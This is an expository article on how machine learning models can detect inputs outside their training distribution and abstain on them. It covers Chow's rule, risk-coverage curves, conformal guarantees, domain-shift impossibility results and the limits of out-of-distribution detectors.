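# Detecting hard problems outside a model's training range and abstaining on them

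## Why should a model decline some hard problems instead of answering them all?

Engineers usually train a machine learning model on problems whose answers somebody can check, then use it on problems that nobody has checked. A low error rate in testing is good evidence of a low error rate in use if the new problems resemble the old ones, but not if they are harder and look unlike anything in training. One fallback is to let the model abstain, which means answering some inputs and returning no answer to others. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) traces this idea to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. The approach is also called selective classification, classification with a reject option, and reliable learning.

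### A model outside its training range

In *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, Goo, Yun and Jung (2026) trained small neural networks on strings of 1 to 40 digits, each digit between 0 and 4, to add up the digits and give the remainder after division by 5. They trained their baseline design seven times, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and the stream of training examples). On new 40-digit strings, all seven networks scored between 98.14% and 100%. On 80-digit strings, their scores ranged from 33.11% to 86.62%, where guessing would score 20%, and at 320 digits the average was 22.92%.

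The networks with seeds 44 and 47 differed by only one test string out of 1,024 at length 40 (98.34% against 98.44%), but by more than 42 points at length 80 (44.14% against 86.62%). Someone who had only the results on short strings would have had no grounds for trusting one network over the other. The researchers could measure the gap because a computer can automatically label strings of any length, but such labels may not exist for a long proof or an intricate piece of software.

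Other designs show the same pattern. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers of up to 40 digits. Ten training runs were all perfect within that range but varied widely beyond it. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with hundreds of random seeds, training on up to 35 digits and testing on 40. At many model sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, one that mostly handled the extra digits and one that mostly failed.

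### Terms

The labelled training problems come from a distribution *P*, and the unlabelled problems that arrive later come from a distribution *Q*. In the remainder task, P produces strings of 1 to 40 digits, each length equally often, and Q might produce 80-digit strings. The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce, so an 80-digit string is outside the support of P, or *off-support* for short.

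P and Q *overlap* when inputs that are likely under Q are also reasonably likely under P. For example, P would overlap with a Q made up only of 40-digit strings, because one in forty strings drawn from P has 40 digits. *Total variation distance* measures how far apart two distributions are, as the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The event "the string has 40 digits" has probability 1/40 under P and 1 under this Q, so the distance is 0.975. The distance reaches its maximum of 1 when two distributions have disjoint supports, as P and a Q of 80-digit strings do.

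In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer to each input stays the same. Arithmetic strings longer than those in training are an example, since the rules of arithmetic do not change with length. A new law on which images are illegal is not covariate shift, because it may change the correct label for an old image.

A *selective classifier* is a predictor *h* together with a set *S* of inputs that it answers. It abstains on all other inputs (theory papers say that it "rejects" them). Its *coverage* is the share of inputs it answers, and its *selective risk* is its error rate on those inputs. Suppose the seed-46 network of Goo and colleagues receives inputs of which half are 40 digits long and half are 80. If it answers everything, its error rate is about 34%. If it abstains on every 80-digit input, its coverage is 50% and its selective risk is about 2%. The same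 policy is less worthwhile for the seed-43 network, which would get only 7% of all the inputs wrong if it answered everything, and would be right on 86% of the 80-digit inputs it declines.

### Two rules that no training set can tell apart

When P and Q overlap, the error rate on Q can be bounded. Suppose that no input is more than *c* times as likely under Q as under P, and that the correct answers stay the same. Then the error rate on Q is at most *c* times the error rate on P, because each input the model gets wrong is at most *c* times as likely under Q. For the Q of 40-digit strings, *c* is 40. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) describes the same kind of condition as a ratio of probability under P to probability under Q that stays above some positive number.

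Where P produces no examples, that ratio is zero and *c* is infinite. Importance sampling, the standard correction, gives more weight to training examples that are more typical of Q, but here there are none to reweight. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) calls this situation typical of the high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning. Bounds that use total variation distance also fail. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a classic bound that adds this distance to the other sources of error, so once the distance reaches 1, the bound allows an error rate of 100%.

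*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that even a cleverer learner could not escape this problem. Its argument can be applied to a yes/no version of the remainder task, which asks whether the sum of the digits is divisible by 5. Rule A answers correctly at every length. Rule B gives the same answers as A up to 40 digits and the opposite answers for longer inputs. Suppose that one of them is the true rule and the learner has to work out which.

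1. The labelled strings from P look the same under A and under B, and the strings from Q carry no labels. The learner therefore receives the same data in both cases and produces the same predictor *h*. (If it uses randomness, it produces the same mix of predictors.)
2. On any 80-digit string A and B give opposite answers, so *h* agrees with exactly one of them and is wrong under the other.
3. Averaging over Q gives err(*h*, A) + err(*h*, B) = 1, where err(*h*, A) is the error rate of *h* on Q if A is the true rule.

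The two error rates average 50% for any *h*, so at least one is 50% or more. More training strings or a larger network would not change this. Assuming covariate shift does not help either, since it holds under both rules. It constrains the labels only on inputs that P and Q share, and here they share none. *On the inductive biases of deep domain adaptation* (2021) calls the assumption "often meaningless", giving the example of a model that learns from photographs of house numbers and then has to read handwritten digits, where no image belongs to both collections.

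Ben-David and colleagues also tried adding assumptions. In one of their examples, the training points sit at the odd multiples of a tiny step along a line, all with label 0, and the test points sit at the even multiples, all with label 1. Any interval contains nearly the same number of points from each set, yet the best single cutoff for the training points is wrong on almost every test point. So it is not enough to assume that the inputs look similar, even with covariate shift. It is also not enough to assume only that some simple rule does well on both P and Q. The two assumptions together are enough, but checking that such a rule exists requires some labels from Q.

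An obvious objection is that rule B is contrived, since nobody believes that divisibility reverses at the 41st digit. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object more generally that worst-case theorems give too much weight to "hard but rare" cases. They instead assign a probability to each possible rule and derive the lowest error that any learner can reach. This error is 1 minus the average, over Q, of the probability of each input's most likely label given the training data. If A and B are equally likely, the error is 50%, as before. If A has a probability of 95%, the error is 5%.

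This correction is fair, but the short strings cannot justify the 95%. A and B fit them equally well, so adding more short strings cannot shift the odds between the two rules. In arithmetic we know which rule to believe, but on a hard problem that nobody can label, the odds are a judgement about the world that the training data cannot correct. Training can also produce rules like B. The seed-46 network matches the true remainder on 98% of 40-digit strings but differs from it on two thirds of 80-digit strings.

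### Four ways to respond

A model can extend what it learned beyond its training range by assuming a structure. For example, a running remainder is updated by the same small step with each new digit, so a model that learns the step correctly is right at any length. Recurrent networks have such a step built in, because they read an input piece by piece and carry a state forward. Transformers lack this built-in step, and Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues found in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) that they tend to learn a separate solution for each length.

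Even the right architecture does not guarantee correct answers outside the training range. The networks of Goo and colleagues had a recurrent step, yet one of them fell to 33%. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) reports that recurrence helped only with suitable representations of the operations and positions, and that performance fell towards chance on much longer inputs. The best run of Zhou and colleagues got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right after training on 40 digits, but it used reversed digits, markers to show which digits belong together, and a carefully chosen encoding of position. Designing these aids required knowledge of the structure of addition.

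Another option is to train on related tasks with longer inputs. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), this extended a model's range up to the length of the related tasks with some random seeds, but accuracy beyond that length stayed low. Results for language models are mixed. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that most methods of training on easy instances help on harder ones, while *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) finds that the benefit shrinks as the gap in difficulty grows.

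One approach is to assume the worst and look for answers that hold under every rule compatible with the training data. This requires a list of candidate rules, and it is useful only where the candidates agree. If both A and B are on the list, no method beats a coin flip on long strings. With a shorter list, the candidates may still agree on many inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the case where the answer is "yes" inside some unknown interval on a line and "no" outside it. A new point between two known "yes" points must be a "yes". A point between the last known "yes" and the next known "no" could be either, so a model that declines those points makes no errors.

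One alternative to abstaining is to collect labels. A single labelled 80-digit string would be enough to distinguish A from B. A hundred random ones would give a network's error rate at that length to within about ten percentage points, easily enough to distinguish seed 44 from seed 47. When labels from Q are scarce, *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (Ben-David et al., 2010) shows how to weigh them against the more plentiful labels from P. But privacy may forbid labelling when the inputs are people's private messages, and the hardest problems may have no reliable labeller. Where labelling is feasible, it can be better than abstaining. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against abstention in tasks such as classifying gender from photographs, where commercial systems have been highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces. For such tasks they would rather collect more diverse training data,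 because a system that declines one group of people far more often than another also does harm.

If the model declines every string longer than 40 digits, it makes no errors on Q under either rule A or rule B, but it also gives no correct answers there. Abstaining requires a way to choose which inputs to decline and a person or system to handle them. It usually also requires a sample of unlabelled inputs from Q. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports a theorem that no amount of labelled data from P can replace such a sample. PQ learning is a theoretical framework for the trade-off between avoiding errors and giving answers, and *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives faster algorithms for it.

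### Unfamiliar problems and difficult problems

A model can be likely to solve some problems that are unlike its training data and likely to fail on others that resemble it. Declining everything beyond 40 digits therefore confuses being unlike the training data with being likely to go wrong.

| | This model will probably be right | This model will probably be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** (P often produces such inputs) | A 40-digit string, for any of the seven baseline networks of Goo and colleagues | An ambiguous handwritten digit, halfway between a 1 and a 7, in a style common in the training set |
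| **Unfamiliar** (P rarely or never produces such inputs) | A 100-digit sum, for the best run of Zhou and colleagues | An 80-digit string, for the seed-46 network of Goo and colleagues |

The ambiguous digit is difficult for any model, because the image fits more than one answer. A familiar problem can also be difficult because a particular model learned it badly. When Zhou and colleagues left out the markers that pair up the digits, some of their transformers did poorly on 40-digit sums, even though their training had included sums of that length.

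Unfamiliarity depends on the input and on P, while difficulty, as meant here, also depends on the model. The seed-46 and seed-47 networks were tested on the same 80-digit strings, and one got 33% of them right while the other got 87%. A detector that uses only the inputs has to make the same abstention decisions for both networks.

The usual measure of such detectors is *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. String length, used as the score, separates 80-digit strings from training strings with an AUROC of 1. But its AUROC is 0.5 for separating the 80-digit strings that the seed-46 network gets wrong from those it gets right, because they all have the same length.

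Out-of-distribution detectors check whether a single input is unfamiliar, and classifier two-sample tests check whether a whole set of inputs is. Other methods, including confidence scores and probes, try to measure difficulty. Probes are small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer will be correct.

Goldwasser and colleagues built one algorithm that looks for unfamiliar inputs and another that comes closer to detecting hard ones. URejectron compares unlabelled training and test inputs and declines test inputs that almost certainly didn't come from the training distribution. Rejectron also uses the training labels. It searches for a second rule that agrees with the model on the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs, and it declines the inputs on which the two disagree. URejectron needs no labels, so it works with any classifier, but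 it may decline inputs on which no such rule would disagree with the model.

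## When should a model abstain, and how is an abstaining model scored?

A model should abstain when a wrong answer would do more harm, on average, than no answer. Chow (1957) turned this into a rule for machines that read printed characters. He weighted errors, abstentions and correct readings, and assumed that the designer already knew the statistics of the characters and the noise. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) reports that he derived the best rule both for a fixed penalty on abstaining and for a limit on how often the machine may abstain.

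### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct answer has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of α. Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer to a particular input is correct. The expected loss from answering is then 1 − *p*, so the model should answer when 1 − *p* ≤ α, or equivalently when *p* ≥ 1 − α.

If the penalty is 1 for an error and α = 0.1 for abstaining, the model should answer only when its probability *p* of being right is at least 90%. At α = 0.4, the threshold drops to 60%. Suppose *p* is 0.95, 0.7 and 0.5 on three inputs. Answering all three gives an expected total penalty of 0.05 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.85. At α = 0.1, the model should answer only the first, which reduces the total to 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.25. At α = 0.4, it should answer the first two, which reduces the total only to 0.05 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.75.

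Abstaining can't improve a model's expected score if the penalty for it, α, is too high. On a yes/no question, the more likely answer is right at least half the time, so there is no reason to abstain if α is 0.5 or more. In the remainder task, which has five possible answers, the limit is 0.8.

The penalty α for abstaining caps the risk of each answer. Most accepted answers fall below the cap, so the error rate that the user ends up with is lower than α. In the example with α = 0.4, the two accepted answers have risks of 5% and 30%, so the selective risk is 17.5%.

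The rule only requires knowing whether *p* is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an abstention cost of 0.2, which sets the threshold at 0.8, so it makes no difference whether a label's probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. Errors matter when they move an estimate across the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Telling a language model the threshold does not remove the need for a good estimate. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions under an instructed threshold of 10%.

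Often nobody can specify α. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where it is hard to say how bad a handover is compared with a mistake. An engineer can instead fix the selective risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize selective risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proved that all three goals lead to the same kind of rule, which is to answer every input whose risk of error is below some cut-off.

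Suppose a policy declines an input with a 5% risk of error and answers an equally common one with a 30% risk. Answering the first and declining the second instead would leave coverage unchanged and lower the selective risk. The best policy therefore answers every input below some risk cut-off, and the goal affects only where that cut-off is. If many inputs are exactly at the cut-off, the policy may have to answer a random share of them. A policy with a target risk of 5% can usually answer some inputs with a 10% risk, because safer answers bring the average down.

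### Confidence scores

Chow could assume that *p* was known. For a neural network, a *confidence score* has to stand in for it.

The usual confidence score is the top softmax probability. The last layer of a classifier produces positive numbers that sum to 1, one for each possible label, and the score is the largest of them. Labels with a score of 0.9 are not necessarily right 90% of the time, even though the scores look like probabilities.

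Another option is ensemble disagreement, where an engineer trains several networks on the same task and treats disagreement between them as a sign of likely error. Training many large networks takes a lot of compute, so a variant called Monte Carlo dropout uses less by running one network many times with a random part of it switched off. Monte Carlo dropout does not always beat the simpler score, top softmax probability. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the two at 60% coverage on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Selecting images by top softmax probability gave an error rate of 10%, and selecting them by the variance between dropout runs gave more than 20%. The two scores did about equally well on two collections of smaller images.

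For language models, researchers often use agreement between repeated samples as a confidence score. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) sampled five answers to each question with some randomness and used the share that matched the model's default answer. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that agreement can fail to detect consistent errors. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, that answer gets the highest possible score.

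### The risk-coverage curve

Once every answer has a score, each threshold gives one value of coverage and one of selective risk. Plotting these pairs for all thresholds gives the *risk-coverage curve*. Selective risk usually rises with coverage, but not necessarily at every step.

Suppose models A and B each answer ten questions and get six right. Ordered from most to least confident, A's answers are one wrong, six right and three wrong. B's are four right, two wrong, one right, two wrong and one right. Each model has 24 possible pairs of a right answer and a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher confidence in 18 of them. Both models' confidence scores therefore have an AUROC of 0.75.

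| | Selective risk at 40% coverage | At 70% coverage | At 100% coverage | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 25% | 14% | 40% | 0.36 |
| Model B | 0% | 29% | 40% | 0.20 |

So the same accuracy and AUROC can go with quite different error rates at a given coverage. The area under the risk-coverage curve averages the selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is picked at random. B is clearly better by this measure, but a user who needs 70% coverage should choose A. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), which trains models to reduce this area, acknowledges that reducing it doesn't guarantee better coverage at any particular target risk.

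AUROC's second limitation, which matters more for hard problems, is that it does not depend on how often the model is wrong. If we replace each of B's four wrong answers with ten wrong answers that have the same score, AUROC is still 0.75, but the overall error rate rises from 40% to 87%. A score can therefore have the same AUROC on hard problems as on easy ones while many more of the accepted answers to the hard problems are wrong.

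Ranking is also different from *calibration*. A model is calibrated if answers with a score of 0.7 are right 70% of the time, and likewise for every other score. If a model is right on 60% of questions and gives each answer a score of 0.6, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which questions to decline. Halving every score ruins the calibration but leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* concludes that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective prediction. This is true of the curve, but choosing a point on it requires either calibrated scores or labelled examples.

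### From held-out examples to a guarantee

A threshold may do well on a labelled sample partly by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm accounts for this. It takes a trained network, any confidence score, a target risk, a small failure probability δ, and *m* labelled examples not used in training.

1. Sort the examples by confidence and try a threshold in the middle. Let *n* be the number of answers at or above it and *e* the number of errors among them.
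2. Find the highest true error rate *b* that is still reasonably compatible with so few errors. This is the *b* for which the chance of seeing *e* errors or fewer in *n* answers is only δ/*k*, where *k* is the number of thresholds the algorithm will try. The binomial formula for that chance is the sum of C(*n*, *j*) *b*ʲ(1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ over *j* from 0 to *e*.
3. If *b* is below the target risk, lower the threshold so that the model answers more. If not, raise it.
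4. Repeat, halving the search range each time. This takes about log₂ *m* rounds, which is the value of *k*.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true selective risk is no higher than the final *b*. The procedure divides δ by *k* because it tries several thresholds on the same examples, and each try adds another chance that the measured risk is low by luck.

An invented example shows the size of these corrections. A model receives 1,000 held-out easy problems and, at some threshold, answers 900 of them with 18 errors, a selective risk of 2%. If the engineer had fixed this threshold in advance, the bound at δ = 5% would be just under 3%. Searching over ten thresholds raises the bound to about 3.5%.

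The method worked on real images as the theorem predicts. Geifman and El-Yaniv took about 10,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and used half to choose thresholds and half for testing. Without abstention, their network misclassified about 6.5% of images. With a target error rate of 1% and δ = 0.001, it answered 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, coverage was only 21% with a target of 2%. The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the score, but a bad score can make coverage very low or leave the bound far from the target.

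*Conformal* methods give similar guarantees, which in their basic form rest on an argument about ranks. Suppose that a developer has 999 held-out questions and wants the model to answer at most 5% of future questions wrongly. She assigns each held-out question the model's confidence if its answer was wrong and zero if it was right. She sets the threshold at the 50th highest of these numbers, and the model answers a new question only if its confidence is above that threshold. If the new question is drawn in the same way as the held-out ones, its own number is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. The model answers it wrongly only if that number is among the top 50, which has a probability of at most 5%.

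This limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including the ones the model declines. Terven and colleagues point out that this share differs from the error rate among the answers given. A model that answers only 10% of questions could meet the 5% limit with half of its answers wrong.

Other conformal methods target selective risk directly. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes one that tries 100 thresholds, computes Geifman and El-Yaniv's binomial bound for each, and keeps the most permissive threshold that passes. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that selective risk can rise or fall as the threshold increases, as it does for model A above, and that a threshold chosen because it passed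 on the sample may fail on the population. To address this, it keeps a safety reserve when setting the threshold.

### The same threshold on harder problems

All these guarantees assume that the test inputs are *exchangeable* with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the combined list is equally likely. This holds when all the inputs are drawn independently from a single distribution, but not when the held-out problems come from P and the test problems come from a different distribution Q.

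Return to the invented model with 18 errors in 900 answers, and give it 1,000 hard problems with the threshold unchanged.

| | Easy problems (P) | Hard problems (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answered | 900 | 600 |
| Errors | 18 | 240 |
| Selective risk | 2% | 40% |

The model declines 40% of the hard problems and 10% of the easy ones, so its scores do fall on the hard problems, but not far enough. With an abstention penalty of 0.1, its errors and abstentions on the hard problems give a total penalty of 240 + 40 = 280, compared with 100 for declining all of them. More held-out easy problems would not help, because they would only move the bound from about 3.5% closer to 2%.

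The error is in the binomial bound's assumption that an accepted test answer is as likely to be wrong as an accepted held-out answer. This assumption can fail even under covariate shift, because the test problems that receive a given score differ from the held-out problems that receive it, and the model may be wrong on more of them.

A guarantee can fail even when only the mix of familiar problems changes. Salem and colleagues tested three small language models on multiple-choice questions. When they shifted the proportions of the question groups, the standard method exceeded its risk limit in up to 47% of trials. They then set separate thresholds for groups defined by features such as subject and difficulty. On the ARC Challenge science questions, this removed the observed violations for two of the models but reduced coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the harder MMLU-Pro, one of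 those two models abstained on everything and the other still slightly exceeded the limit in its worst group. Setting these thresholds also requires labelled examples from each group, which are unavailable for problems unlike anything in the held-out set.

Reweighting the held-out examples runs into the same difficulty. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025), the remaining gap in the guarantee is small if some held-out examples resemble the new inputs and the scores behave similarly on both. If no held-out examples resemble the new inputs, the method becomes more cautious. Citing the impossibility theorems of Ben-David and colleagues, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Suitability Filter* that without assumptions about how the two distributions differ, calibrating any estimate of whether a model's answers are correct on one distribution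 cannot ensure that it is calibrated on the other. It helps to assume that the new inputs form a subgroup of the old distribution, but this excludes off-support problems by definition. However, Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, get a guarantee for Chow's fixed cost under arbitrary shift by also using the unlabelled test inputs.

### Question answering under domain shift

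In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) measured the problem on BERT, an early transformer. They trained it on SQuAD, where the answer to each question is a phrase in a given Wikipedia passage, and tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD and one of five other datasets, which included trivia, news and multi-step questions. BERT answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of the questions from the other datasets, depending on the dataset.

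The model's top softmax probability was lower on the unfamiliar questions, but still too high given how often its answers were right. Among answers with a score of 0.6, about 80% were right if the question came from SQuAD and about 45% if it came from elsewhere. A single threshold therefore let through too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions.

To address this, they trained a second, much simpler model, called a calibrator, to predict whether BERT's answer was correct. Its inputs were the lengths of the passage and the answer and the five highest softmax probabilities. They trained it on SQuAD questions plus 1,600 questions from one of the other five datasets, never the one used in the test. The results are averages over all 20 such pairings.

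| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Same, with BERT also trained on the extra dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the extra dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the original BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Training on some unfamiliar questions thus helped with others, though more than half of the gap to a perfect ranking remained. The gain was larger when the extra dataset resembled the test data. It almost disappeared when the test contained only SQuAD questions or only unfamiliar ones, so the main difficulty was comparing scores across the two kinds. Averaging the answer's probability over 30 dropout runs gave 57.5% coverage at 80% accuracy, slightly better than the calibrator, but took 30 times as much computation.

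Kamath and colleagues read these coverages off the test set's risk-coverage curve, using its labels to find the point with 80% accuracy. A developer without such labels could not set the threshold this way. The table measures how well each score ranks the answers, and choosing a threshold on familiar data and then applying it to unfamiliar data is harder.

Terven and colleagues ran that harder test on Qwen3-14B, a current open-weight language model that had to answer factual questions from memory. A correct answer earned 1 − τ points, an error lost τ points and abstaining scored zero, which is Chow's rule with τ = 1 − α. They tested two ways of deciding when to abstain, at thresholds τ of 0.65 and 0.85. In the first, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used 500 labelled questions from TriviaQA to turn the result into a probability. The second, a learned selector, was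 a copy of the model with a small add-on that they trained on 8,000 of the model's answers, marked right or wrong. They then applied both methods to a second dataset, NQ-Open, without refitting.

On new TriviaQA questions, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open it still beat the simpler method, but its average score was below zero, so a system that always abstained would have done better. Reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining gave no consistent gains. Unlike the best calibrator of Kamath and colleagues, the selector was trained without questions from outside its own dataset. The model was medium-sized and ran with its extended reasoning switched off, so the result may not carry over to the strongest systems of 2026.

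Confidence can also become worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested models that pick out names in financial texts. For a BERT-like model, the top softmax probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.922 on familiar text, but only 0.633 on news and 0.615 on tweets. A less accurate generative model dropped less, from 0.801 to 0.690 on news and 0.721 on tweets. Agreement between its repeated samples did no better, at 0.671 and 0.682, and under shift the answers with the highest agreement were sometimes consistently wrong. In biomedical question answering, *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* found an AUROC of about 0.5 under an extreme shift in difficulty. When the ranking is that close to random, raising the confidence threshold reduces coverage but barely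 lowers the error rate.

Some thresholds transfer between datasets. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on LongFact, a test of factual accuracy in long texts, and applied them to FactScore, another such test. The risk stayed broadly in line with the targets, especially the stricter ones. The transfer may have worked because the two tests are similar, but the held-out scores alone could not have shown in advance that it would.

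## Can an out-of-distribution detector recognise a problem unlike the training data?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives every input a score and flags those beyond a threshold. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes this as a hypothesis test on a single sample. The starting assumption is that the input came from P, and an extreme enough score overturns it. (Tests on whole sets of inputs can pick up fainter differences.)

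A developer who has no examples from Q must set the threshold using P alone, for instance so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. The share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass at that threshold is called *FPR95*. A score that perfectly separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs has an FPR95 of 0%, while one that ignores the input has an FPR95 of 95%.

### Five common scores

The second-to-last layer of a classifier turns an input *x* into a list of numbers *z*, its *features*. The last layer turns these into *logits* *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, one for each label, and then into softmax probabilities. Most detectors use the features or the logits. Others use a generative model, which learns how probable different inputs are.

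| Score | Formula | Flags *x* if the score is | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | largest exp(*f*ₖ) / sum of all exp(*f*ⱼ) | low | Is one known label clearly ahead of the others? |
| Energy | −log(sum of all exp(*f*ₖ)) | high | Are the logits low for every known label? |
| Mahalanobis distance | smallest (*z* − μ_c)ᵀ *V*⁻¹ (*z* − μ_c) over classes *c* | high | Are the features far from the average of every class? |
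| Nearest neighbours | distance from *z* to the *r*-th closest training example | high | Are there few training examples nearby? |
| Likelihood | log *p*(*x*) under a generative model | low | Does the model of P give inputs like this a low density? |

The softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. With two labels, logits of 10 and 0 give the same top probability as logits of 3 and −7, about 0.99995. The energies are about −10 and −3, so an energy threshold can flag the input with the lower logits.

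In the Mahalanobis distance, μ_c is the average feature vector of class *c* and *V* is the covariance matrix, which measures how much the features vary around these averages. A difference of 2 from the average adds 4 to the score along a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but 400 where it is 0.1. Nearest-neighbour methods do not assume that a covariance matrix describes the shape of a class.

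Whether *x* came from P is not one of the questions in the table. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this mismatch causes errors that better formulas cannot remove.

### Features that miss the difference

Li and colleagues trained a small image classifier on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. They then tested it on photographs of dogs. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs, and the dogs' features almost completely overlapped with those of the cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

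To find out how common this is, Li and colleagues took four larger classifiers trained on ImageNet and three sources of unfamiliar images: objects outside the training classes (a set called ImageNet-OOD), textures, and nature photographs. For each combination, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones using the features of both. On the more challenging sets, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. They call its remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses those features, which is slightly too strong because a curved boundary may separate groups that a straight one can't.

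The features can also contain useful information that the detector doesn't use. Li and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 256 directions, choosing the number that worked best for each set of unfamiliar images. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped to detect ImageNet-OOD made it harder to detect textures and nature photographs, so a developer can't tell which directions to keep without knowing what kind of unfamiliar images the model will receive.

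Training the oracle requires examples of both kinds of input but no correct answers. A developer with a batch of unlabelled hard problems could therefore train such an oracle, which is the idea behind classifier two-sample tests. The result of Li and colleagues counts most against detectors built before any problems from Q are available.

### Uncertainty about the label

Logit-based scores poorly distinguish inputs with ambiguous labels from unfamiliar inputs. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label fits and the top softmax probability is low, even though they come from P. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6. Classifiers also made the opposite error, assigning striped textures to ImageNet classes with high confidence, and every logit-based score did about as well as chance on them. Across 14 models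 and the three unfamiliar sets, the average FPR95 of the maximum softmax probability was 66.5%.

Li and colleagues found similar results for language. They tested BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BART was right on 96% of familiar sentence pairs. On SNLI, a collection of pairs drawn from image captions, FPR95 was between 95% and 96% for all four scores, no better than ignoring the input. On pairs adapted from a question-answering dataset, it was between 83% and 88%. However, SNLI uses the same three-way task that BART was trained on, so BART may well answer many of its pairs correctly, and it is not necessarily a mistake for a system to answer them instead of abstaining.

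### Attempts at repair

*Outlier exposure* adds unfamiliar examples to the training data and trains the classifier to give every label the same probability on them. When Li and colleagues tried it on a CIFAR-10 classifier, detection improved on most sets with new classes, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. Accuracy fell by over 10% on images that showed the familiar classes in an altered style or quality. This is a serious drawback if the hard problems follow the same rules as the easy ones, because the training discourages the model from extending what it has learned.

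Another option is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained such a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It put bottles and cans in that class but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

Ensembles are meant to measure *epistemic* uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which rule is right given limited data. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty vanishes as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They kept the features of an ImageNet classifier fixed and put a probability distribution over the weights of a new last layer. More training data narrowed the distribution and made out-of-distribution detection worse.

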